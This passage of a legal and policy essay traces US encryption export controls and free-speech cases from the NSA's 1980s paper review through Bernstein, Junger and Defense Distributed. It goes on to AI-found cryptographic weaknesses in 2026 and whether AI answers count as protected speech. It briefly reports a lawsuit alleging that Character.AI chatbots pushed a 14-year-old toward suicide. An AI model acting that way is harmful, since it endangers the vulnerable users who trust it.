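The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of nine in 1980 to find a compromise. The members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring every cryptography paper to go to the NSA before publication. They rejected this, partly because nobody in the group had sought a security clearance and they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

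Under the voluntary scheme they recommended, an author sent a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency promptly returned it with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explained them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author was free to publish regardless of the committee's view.

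By the autumn of 1982 the scheme had handled about 46 papers, a substantial share for a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those were resolved. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found the arrangement still in effect. The NSA had asked for only a few changes over the whole period, and there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

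Davida, the only member of the group to vote against the scheme, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, which never happened for cryptography papers. The NSA was also dissatisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through while a journal was already considering it, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field.

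The scheme's good record owes a lot to the field's small size. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and that the NSA understood their papers as well as anyone. He thought other sciences lacked these advantages. The scheme also required very little of authors, so it is hard to tell whether it protected anything. If the NSA had objected to forty papers instead of two, researchers might have stopped cooperating.

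### Snuffle

The voluntary scheme dealt with papers, but the ITAR also covered encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought it absurd that the rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. Programmers use these functions to check files for errors and to sign documents. Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program built from a hash function, to show that building one was easy.

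Suppose two people share a secret key. The sender combines the key with the messages already sent, runs the result through the hash function, and uses the output to encrypt the next few characters. The receiver has seen the same earlier traffic, so he can use the key to compute the same output and decrypt the characters. An eavesdropper who has seen the traffic can't compute the output without the key.

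According to the appeal decision in his case, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), Bernstein described the method in a mathematical paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and later in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one.

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the paper, the code and the instructions. The rules required him to submit his ideas for review and register as an arms dealer before applying, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported his case. Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June the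 department said it had never meant to restrict the paper.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In 1996 she held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the ITAR's licensing rules for encryption were an invalid prior restraint. President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department at the end of that year, so Bernstein added Commerce to the suit. In 1997 Patel found the new rules in the EAR invalid for the same reason and ordered Commerce not to enforce them. The appeals court suspended her order a few weeks later without explanation, according to EFF's list of the filings.

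### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether source code is expression. One of Bernstein's witnesses, the MIT computer scientist Harold Abelson, had used square roots to show how code expresses ideas. A textbook can define the square root of X as the number that, multiplied by itself, gives X, but this definition doesn't show how to find the number. An ancient method finds it by guessing, dividing X by the guess, averaging the two, and repeating with the average as the new guess. For X = 2 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.5 and about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. Abelson then wrote the same method in a programming language. His point was that code is a precise way to state how to do something, and cryptographers use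 it to explain their methods to each other.

The government hardly disputed this. It argued that source code differs from blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it, and that people write it partly for other people to read. She also rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government the power to license speech. The government's argument was awkward for the rest of export control, because the government was treating blueprints and manuals as ordinary expression, while the ITAR classify them as technical data.

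The government can still require a licence for expression if the licensing system has proper safeguards. Fletcher took her test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which requires a short, fixed time for decisions and prompt review by a court. Commerce officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which she considered hardly a limit. They had, and still have, 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not then go to court. An official could therefore keep a scientist from publishing indefinitely without having to justify it to a judge. This part of the opinion is stronger than the part about code because it would apply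 equally to a licence for a drawing or a lecture.

Fletcher called her holding narrow. She did not say that all software is expression, and she gave no view on object code. She also did not have to weigh a real emergency, because the government never claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. But because she declined to edit the regulations line by line, she upheld an order that went further than her reasoning and also covered encryption devices and technology.

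Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that academics like Bernstein use source code to discuss ideas, but argued that most people who obtain encryption code never read it. They want to keep their messages secret, and the code builds the machine that does this with a few keystrokes. He therefore saw exporting code as conduct, closer to shipping a device than to handing out leaflets. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

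Nelson was probably right about how most people use encryption software, though Fletcher could reply that the government had given the court no evidence of this. Nelson's view fits Snuffle badly, because Snuffle could not encrypt anything as written, but it fits a finished commercial program much better. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, acknowledged that Nelson had a valid point and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

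The government asked for a larger panel to rehear the case, and on September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge ordered a rehearing and withdrew the opinion (Hug, 1999). Commerce rewrote its rules in January 2000, Bernstein's lawyers asked the court to send the case back to Patel, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein then challenged the new rules. Patel dismissed his claims against Commerce in July 2003 because he could not show that anyone was likely to enforce the rules against him, according to the Linux news site LWN. She dismissed the rest in October, after the government gave what McCullagh (2003), a technology reporter, called assurances that it would not enforce parts of the rules. For example, a Justice Department lawyer had told her that researchers working together at a conference need not email the government every time they changed an algorithm.

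The Ninth Circuit's opinion is therefore not binding precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit. Patel's rulings are trial court decisions and do not bind other judges. In June 2026 EFF, writing against the order on Anthropic's models, credited the litigation of the 1990s with helping to establish that "code is speech". That is a fair account of the history, but a lawyer who needs an appellate ruling has to find one in another case.

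### The book and the disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the rules by asking the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department said the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department said the disk was a munition.

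Karn sued in Washington and lost in 1996. The trial judge was willing to assume that the code on the disk was speech, but thought the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. A foreign army could run the code from the disk at once, but would have to type in the code from the book before running it. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in 1997 because control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, so it never ruled on the constitutional question.

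The Commerce Department's rules kept the distinction between code in a book and code on a disk, though the practical difference was small. The department also reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the encryption program PGP from books that its publisher had legally shipped from the United States. The restriction on electronic code delayed them only by the time needed to scan and proofread a few thousand pages.

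Commerce applied the same distinction to Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland. It told him that he could export his textbook on computers and the law without a licence, but not the encryption programs that went with it. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly to transfer a function rather than to communicate an idea. Nelson relied on this decision in his dissent.

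In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians communicate through scores that most people cannot read. A court still considers what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether those reasons justified the licensing rules. The rules had just changed, so it sent the case back to the trial court.

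Bernstein had won at both levels and Junger had lost at the first, yet Junger's case became the leading authority for treating programs as protected speech. LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* reproduces Junger's later remarks on this odd result. The decision in Junger's case binds federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it does not rule out every licence requirement for code.

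### What changed in 2000

Key length largely determined whether a company could sell an encryption product abroad. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The table leaves out embargoed countries, for which stricter rules apply.

| Item | 1997 to 1999 | From January 2000 | Now |
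|---|---|---|---|
| Source code printed in a book | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| The same code, free on a website | Licence | No licence, but the author had to send the government a copy or the web address | No notice either, unless the cryptography is non-standard |
| A retail program with strong encryption | Usually a licence if the key was longer than 40 bits (56 from the end of 1998) | No licence for most buyers after a single government review | Usually no licence, though some products still need a review |

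"Non-standard" cryptography means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. A student who wants to post the code for a new cipher today might still have to send an email first, unless he has already published the method in a paper.

Strong encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, but most of it is exported under licence exceptions, which the Commerce Department could narrow. Military encryption systems remain on the Munitions List. The Commerce list also covers products designed to defeat encryption and the technology required to develop them. The limits on selling these are tighter when the buyer is a government outside a group of friendly countries. An American who has found an unpublished way to break a widely used cipher may therefore need a licence before explaining it to a foreign colleague.

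### Why the government gave way

EFF gives the courts much of the credit for the new policy. The timing lends this some support, since the White House announced the policy in September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit's decision. The freedom to post source code also gave academics most of what Bernstein had asked for.

But the government had also had some success in court. It had won Karn's case and the first round against Junger, and the Ninth Circuit had kept Patel's order suspended. The new rules also freed retail programs, which are sold as object code. No court had required that, and Fletcher had expressly left object code aside. Companies wanted that change much more than professors did.

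Companies had been pressing for looser export controls for years. The government had issued a 56-bit encryption standard in 1977, and by 1986, as the National Research Council recounts, the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. Yet in 1996 the export limit for most products was still 40 bits, so American firms often had to make a weaker version for foreign customers or lose them to a foreign supplier. In a 1997 brief supporting Bernstein, the encryption company RSA Data Security and others argued that the controls encouraged programmers to write good encryption software outside the United States. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but Commerce's rules lend their claim some support. Exporters of other software could argue that foreigners could already get the same thing elsewhere, while exporters of encryption were barred from making that argument, which suggests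 that officials knew how often it would succeed. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

Commercial pressure and foreign supply are probably the main reasons the government relaxed its controls, and the lawsuits explain why it included free source code. The lawsuits may also have affected the timing, since a government that expects to lose a test case has a reason to change the rule first. Anyone applying the Corson panel's fourth criterion, whether foreigners could supply the same technology, would have predicted the outcome.

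### The weaknesses found in 2026

By 2026 the concern had shifted from making codes to breaking them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a version of the AES cipher with fewer than the usual number of rounds, the repeated steps in which it scrambles data. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist quantum computers, and AI could test them before everyone depended on them.

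Other findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. One fear was that China would steal the results. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine any further research to a small team working with the agency.

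On December 2, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a weakness can seriously threaten secrets that must last twenty years without endangering a bank transfer this week.

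In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" of some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithm. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

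The statement announced no pause and did not mention a request for one. Three days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI. What the agency asked for remains contested, but the companies' own account confirms that officials helped decide what the public would learn.

### Whether slowing the research would help

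The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and give defenders time to act. She objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. And nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

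Her first argument is very strong, because the weaknesses existed before anyone found them, and a defender who doesn't know about a flaw cannot replace the cipher. Her second depends on how far ahead the American companies are. If the work takes models and computing power that only three firms have, a pause could gain some time, which according to the Bucy report is all that export control can ever gain. Defenders could use that time, because the replacement standards already exist and the NSA could urge everyone to adopt them without revealing the flaw. That is a reason to withhold the methods for a while, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for flaws, particularly if a rival could steal what the companies have already found.

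The 2026 arrangement resembles the one from the early 1980s in that the NSA again relied on cooperation, dealt with very few parties and understood the subject at least as well as they did. It also faced roughly the blockbuster it had worried about in 1982, and this time the companies told it before publication.

The older scheme, however, covered finished papers, while the reported request covered the research itself. An author in 1982 could ask for reasons, appeal to a committee on which the NSA's nominees were a minority, and publish anyway. Anyone could read the rules and learn how many papers had drawn objections. Nothing comparable has appeared for the AI companies, and VandeHei compares the NSA's wider role in examining unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". The companies may also find it harder to refuse than a professor did, because they depend on the government's goodwill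 for contracts and export permission. A company would have little to challenge in a lawsuit like Bernstein's. He could show a judge a letter demanding a licence, but a company that agrees to a private request has no such letter and probably doesn't want to sue.

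## What the First Amendment allows

Bernstein's lawsuit left no appellate ruling that binds other courts, so whether officials may require a license for technical explanations depends on other cases. Judges in those cases apply several tests in turn.

Courts first decide whether the First Amendment covers what the government has restricted. Someone who gives a bank robber the plan of a vault cannot claim free speech, because his words are part of the robbery. If the Amendment does not apply, the government needs little more than a rational reason for its rule.

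If the First Amendment applies, the level of scrutiny depends largely on whether the rule targets content or function. A rule aimed at what people say normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it has to. A rule aimed at something else, such as what a program does when it runs, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny and often wins under intermediate scrutiny. Export rules are hard to classify because a drawing of a missile is dangerous for what a reader can learn from it.

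In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although several justices thought the government might prosecute them afterwards. A licence requirement also restricts speech in advance, so it is harder to defend in court than a later punishment.

A licensing scheme for speech also needs the procedural safeguards of *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case that Fletcher applied to Bernstein's licence. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland convicted him, though it conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the censor must go to court and prove the film is unprotected, that any ban before a judge rules must be brief, and that the judge must decide promptly.

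In export licensing, by contrast, the exporter has to persuade the officials, and Congress has shielded many of their decisions from ordinary court review, though an exporter can still bring a constitutional claim, as Bernstein did. But the Supreme Court does not require Freedman's safeguards for every permit. In 2002 it let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without those safeguards, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone said. Whether export licences need them therefore depends on whether a court sees the licensing rules as rules about content.

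### A contract with a French firm

In the 1970s Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French firm technical help with a tape-wrapping programme. The State Department refused a licence, but the company carried out the contract. The trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Vernon Edler a suspended two-year sentence, with ten weekends in a jail-type institution, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). Edler argued that the government could not make him get a licence to speak.

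Read literally, the ITAR of the time covered a great deal of ordinary scientific exchange. The Ninth Circuit upheld the regulations by reading them to cover only technical data "significantly and directly related to specific articles" on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. Under this reading, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign firm get military equipment and did not restrain protected speech. The court ordered a new trial under the narrower reading.

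Edler also argued that the information was widely available in the United States, but the court held that this was not a constitutional defense. The ITAR now exclude public domain information from the definition of technical data, so this holding matters mainly for defense services. The decision would do little to help the consultant who brings only textbooks to the rifle sight company in Turin, since she too is assisting a foreign enterprise with a weapon.

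### The Justice Department's doubts

In May 1978 John Harmon, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, sent President Carter's science adviser an opinion on encryption research. *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* concluded that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Harmon thought two changes might make it constitutional. The State Department could define more precisely when it would refuse a licence, and the government could take responsibility for getting prompt court review whenever it refused one. The second change is essentially Freedman's rule.

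When the State Department drafted new rules, it narrowed their coverage but did not add the court review. Harmon's successor, Theodore Olson, assessed the draft in the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). He thought the State Department could require licenses for people who agree to help a foreign firm acquire or use arms technology. He compared them to conspirators, but admitted that a bank robbery is a crime, while a French company that makes missile parts in France breaks no American law. He answered that because the United States cannot control the French company, it can control the Americans who help it.

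Olson also thought the department could probably license sales material containing technical data, because courts give advertising less protection. But he warned against applying this to everything people sell. He pointed out that books are still protected when their writers charge for them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that charges for answers.

Olson objected to applying the draft to speakers with no connection to a foreign enterprise, such as a university lecturer or an engineer who discusses theory with foreign friends at home. Both might have reason to know that a listener could take the information abroad and use it to make weapons. Olson thought this was not enough to justify a licence requirement unless there was something like a grave and immediate threat to national security. He described the distinction as one "between conspiracy and assembly, incitement and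 informing".

Under Olson's analysis, the government can restrict the jet engine engineer's email to Munich, because her firm has an arrangement with a foreign supplier. It is less clear whether it can restrict her conversation with the German at the next desk. He works for the same American company, so no foreign firm is involved, and she may have no reason to expect him to take the process back to Germany. But Olson was not writing about colleagues discussing their employer's trade secrets, and a court might well treat that as business conduct. Roth's appeal did not settle the question, because it concerned what he had to know to be convicted, not free speech.

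Four weeks later Olson was more critical of the Commerce Department's draft rules. In the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981), he wrote that courts had never given scientific and technical material less than full protection. He doubted that they would make a professor get a licence before telling foreign students something useful for overhauling computer chips. He thought there was a considerable likelihood that a court would strike down the whole draft. He advised Commerce to license only disclosures very likely to cause grave harm, such as giving an adversary data with direct military applications. The government could punish a much wider range of disclosures afterwards, if the speaker knew or intended that the export would probably harm national security. Under that system, exporters could ask officials for advice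 but would not have to.

Neither department took that route. By 1984 the State Department had drafted new regulations that, apart from their exemptions, covered every disclosure of technical data to a foreign person in the United States, even if the speaker had no reason to think the data would leave the country. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) called the draft an improvement overall but said it still raised serious constitutional questions. The office also differed from the Ninth Circuit in that it could not conceive of circumstances in which the government could restrict the export of information already in the public domain.

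These opinions advised officials and do not bind judges. The exemptions for fundamental research and published information now cover many of the cases that worried Olson, including most of the professor's lectures. But the system still relies on licences, and the exporter must still find a way to get judicial review.

### Advice to a terrorist group

The government's strongest precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about terrorism law rather than export control. A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups on the State Department's terrorist list. One listed group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), had fought a long armed campaign against Turkey. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to teach the PKK to resolve disputes peacefully through international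 law and to petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress could forbid this.

Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's argument that the statute regulated only conduct. The plaintiffs wanted to speak to the PKK, and whether they committed a crime depended on what they said. They could share general knowledge, but not teach a "specific skill" or give advice drawn from "specialized knowledge". Because this restricted speech based on its content, Roberts applied a demanding test, which the statute passed. He reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate, and that judges should respect the conclusions of Congress and the executive about foreign threats.

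Justice Stephen Breyer answered in dissent that the government had not shown how lessons in petitioning the United Nations would lead to terrorism. He would have required proof that the speaker knew or intended that the help would serve violent ends. His objection has some force against the statute but much less against export control. If a consultant tells a hostile army how to improve its rifle sights, the advice itself makes the army more dangerous, whether or not it also frees resources for violence.

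The ruling in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project closely fits the ITAR's defense service rule, since both concern help tailored to a known foreign recipient and distinguish specialised assistance from general knowledge. If the government can forbid giving a foreign terrorist group expert advice on peaceful petitions, it can very probably forbid giving a foreign military expert advice on missiles.

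Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project supports the government much less when someone publishes the same advice to the world. Roberts stressed that the statute let people speak independently about the PKK, even in its favour, and he declined to suggest that a ban on independent speech would be valid. The statute also applied only to named groups and to people who knew of a group's listing or its terrorism. It relied on punishment rather than a general system of licences. A rule that treats every German engineer as a restricted listener is much less closely tied to danger than one limited to listed terrorist organisations.

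Lower courts have sometimes applied a more lenient test than Roberts did. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Chi Mak, an engineer at a California defence contractor, for trying to export submarine technology to China. The court treated the arms export rules as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. That is hard to reconcile with Roberts's reasoning, since whether an engineer needs a licence depends on what she tells the listener. But a stricter test may not have helped Mak, because a ban on sending naval data to China would probably survive any test.

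### Files that print a gun

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, tested the rules on publication by posting files for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them. The company removed the files and filed commodity jurisdiction requests. The department answered almost two years later, and only after the company had sued.

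In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, two to one, to lift the restriction while the lawsuit continued. The majority compared harms without saying who would probably win on free speech. If the company later won, it would have lost only time, but if it posted the files and later lost, nobody could recall them. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, and the argument has the same weakness here. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought the restriction was a content-based prior restraint and almost certainly unconstitutional.

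The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Washington and other states sued at once, and Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the release. He later set aside the department's decision because it had not properly explained its change of position. When the government moved control of most gun files to the Commerce Department in 2020, the states went back to Lasnik and won again. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decisions to remove items from the Munitions List. These rulings concerned administrative law, and after six years of litigation no appeals court had decided whether the federal government may require a licence to post a gun file.

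*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, describes the company's next dispute, with New Jersey. In 2018 the state made it a crime to give anyone there, other than licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed sued again, arguing that all computer code is protected speech.

In February 2026 a unanimous Third Circuit disagreed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone claiming protection has to show that a particular use of code communicates something. Courts should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with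 sheet music in Junger's case because a score has no purely functional use, while code can make something happen without expressing anything.

She found a closer comparison in older cases about aeronautical charts. Courts have treated such a chart as a product, more like a compass, because a pilot depends on it to fly, but they have protected a book on mushrooms as expression even though readers relied on it and fell ill.

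Krause left open whether the First Amendment protects gun files. The company lost because its complaint grouped printable designs with text files about firearms law and said too little about what each file did. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, but it declined. A better-prepared plaintiff could supply those facts.

Krause's test may let the government restrict some programs without having to justify the restriction, as earlier courts required. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech because programmers could read it. The court upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program did, but the government first had to justify the ban.

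Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve the difference by deciding whether the First Amendment covers communicative code as such, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. The Third Circuit had refused a rehearing in April, and the petition arrived on August 10, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights website, reports that in September the justices told New Jersey to respond. Such an order is usually a sign that at least one justice is interested, though most petitions that prompt one still fail.

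### Whose speech an AI answer is

An AI model's answer is usually in plain language, so it looks more like speech than a computer file for making a gun does. But speech normally has a speaker, and it is not obvious who the speaker is when a model produces the answer.

The company might be the speaker. It chooses the training data, sets the model's tone and decides what the model should refuse, and the Supreme Court has recognised that selecting and arranging material can be expressive. But those choices are general. If a model works out how to thin a camera's plates, perhaps nobody at the company knows the method, so it is hard to call the method the company's message. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in 2024 about social media platforms that leave their decisions to AI.

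Mark and Scher prefer to base First Amendment protection on the user's rights, and they doubt that the model has any. They think courts will protect text that people create with a model, just as courts protect other tools for speaking, even if the model does not produce quite what the user intended. They consider the model's answers separately from its training algorithms and weights. The algorithms are probably protected because engineers read and discuss them. The case for the weights is weaker because they are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and people do not discuss them individually.

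Their argument about tools works well for a user who asks a model to draft a letter to a newspaper, but badly for one who asks how to seal a sensor array, because she wants to learn something and has no message of her own. Her better claim is a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign senders had no evident rights of their own. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar whom Mark and Scher cite, argues that the law protects speech by foreign propagandists and even the dead because the listener benefits. Mark and Scher call this perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting AI output, but they add that a listener cannot turn just any sound, such as that of a falling tree, into speech.

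The argument from listeners' rights is weakest for the people export rules most often target, who are foreigners abroad. Americans have a right to receive information, and foreigners living in the United States can generally claim First Amendment rights too. Foreigners abroad generally cannot, as Olson said of foreign arms makers in 1981. Listeners would have a much stronger claim against a control that also cut off American users.

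Peter Salib, another law professor cited by Mark and Scher, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. If he is right, the government could regulate answers much as it regulates other products.

The best-known ruling on the subject came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the company's chatbots had pushed him to it. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the company compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected.

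On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. The law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. That title therefore overstates the ruling. The Star's *US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* (2025) reported that she had rejected the company's argument "at least for now", and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the decision a "punt". The parties later agreed to settle, as *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

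Conway's main complaint was that the company had not explained why words that a model strings together are speech. A company defending a technical answer could probably give a better explanation. Krause's test suggests it would have to show that the answer communicates something to a person. An explanation in English does this, and the reader can question it, learn from it or reject it. A model that sends settings straight to a factory machine may communicate nothing to anyone. Many answers fall in between. A user who follows forty steps without understanding them is using the answer much as a pilot uses a chart.

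The *Humanitarian Law Project* ruling would help the government's case if the company knew that a user belonged to a foreign weapons programme. The model responds to that user's particular problem, as a consultant would. But a company that offers the same service to millions of strangers has no such relationship with most of them, and in that respect it looks more like a publisher.

A court can also strike down an otherwise lawful rule because of the government's motive. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. EFF says this came after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. A court issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. EFF argued in a brief that they were unconstitutional retaliation. It considers export controls on AI models especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair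 standards, though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules.

### From the safest controls to the most exposed

The table ranks forms of control by how likely they are to survive a free speech challenge. The ranking applies to unclassified information, and the middle rows involve a good deal of guesswork.

| Control | Prospects in court | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing expert help with weapons to a foreign military or listed group | Safest | *Edler* and *Humanitarian Law Project* both support it |
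| Licensing exports of model weights or ready-to-run programs | Fairly safe | They mainly instruct machines, though no appeals court has ruled on weights |
| Licensing private disclosure of a firm's know-how to a foreign employee | Probably safe | It resembles business conduct, but Olson's reasoning leaves room for a challenge |
| Blocking AI answers to foreigners abroad | Uncertain | The listeners have weak claims, but the company may have its own |
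| Licensing AI answers to everyone, including Americans | Exposed | It would restrict American listeners in advance, on the basis of content |
| Licensing lectures, papers or readable source code before publication | Very exposed | It is a prior restraint on speech to the public |
| Forbidding people to repeat what is already public | Most exposed | It restricts speech and protects little |

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing in general. They expect courts to accept a government approval system for AI models as an "administrative" prior restraint, even if the First Amendment applies, because its procedures would protect developers. They think courts would be less likely to uphold secrecy rules for AI research, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. But Maryland's film censors also ran an administrative system, and they lost in court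 because its procedures were inadequate. Commerce's current licensing rules could be challenged on the same ground if a court treated answers as speech. Congress could strengthen them by adopting Harmon's 1978 proposal, which would set precise grounds for refusing a license and require the government to go promptly to a judge.

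## Whether access to an AI model is an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required export licences for two AI models that Anthropic kept on servers. Customers could send the models questions and read the answers, but they never received the models themselves. Commerce's power to require the licences depends on whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model. The government withdrew the order before any court decided that question.

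### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos has fewer filters, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners doing defensive security work.

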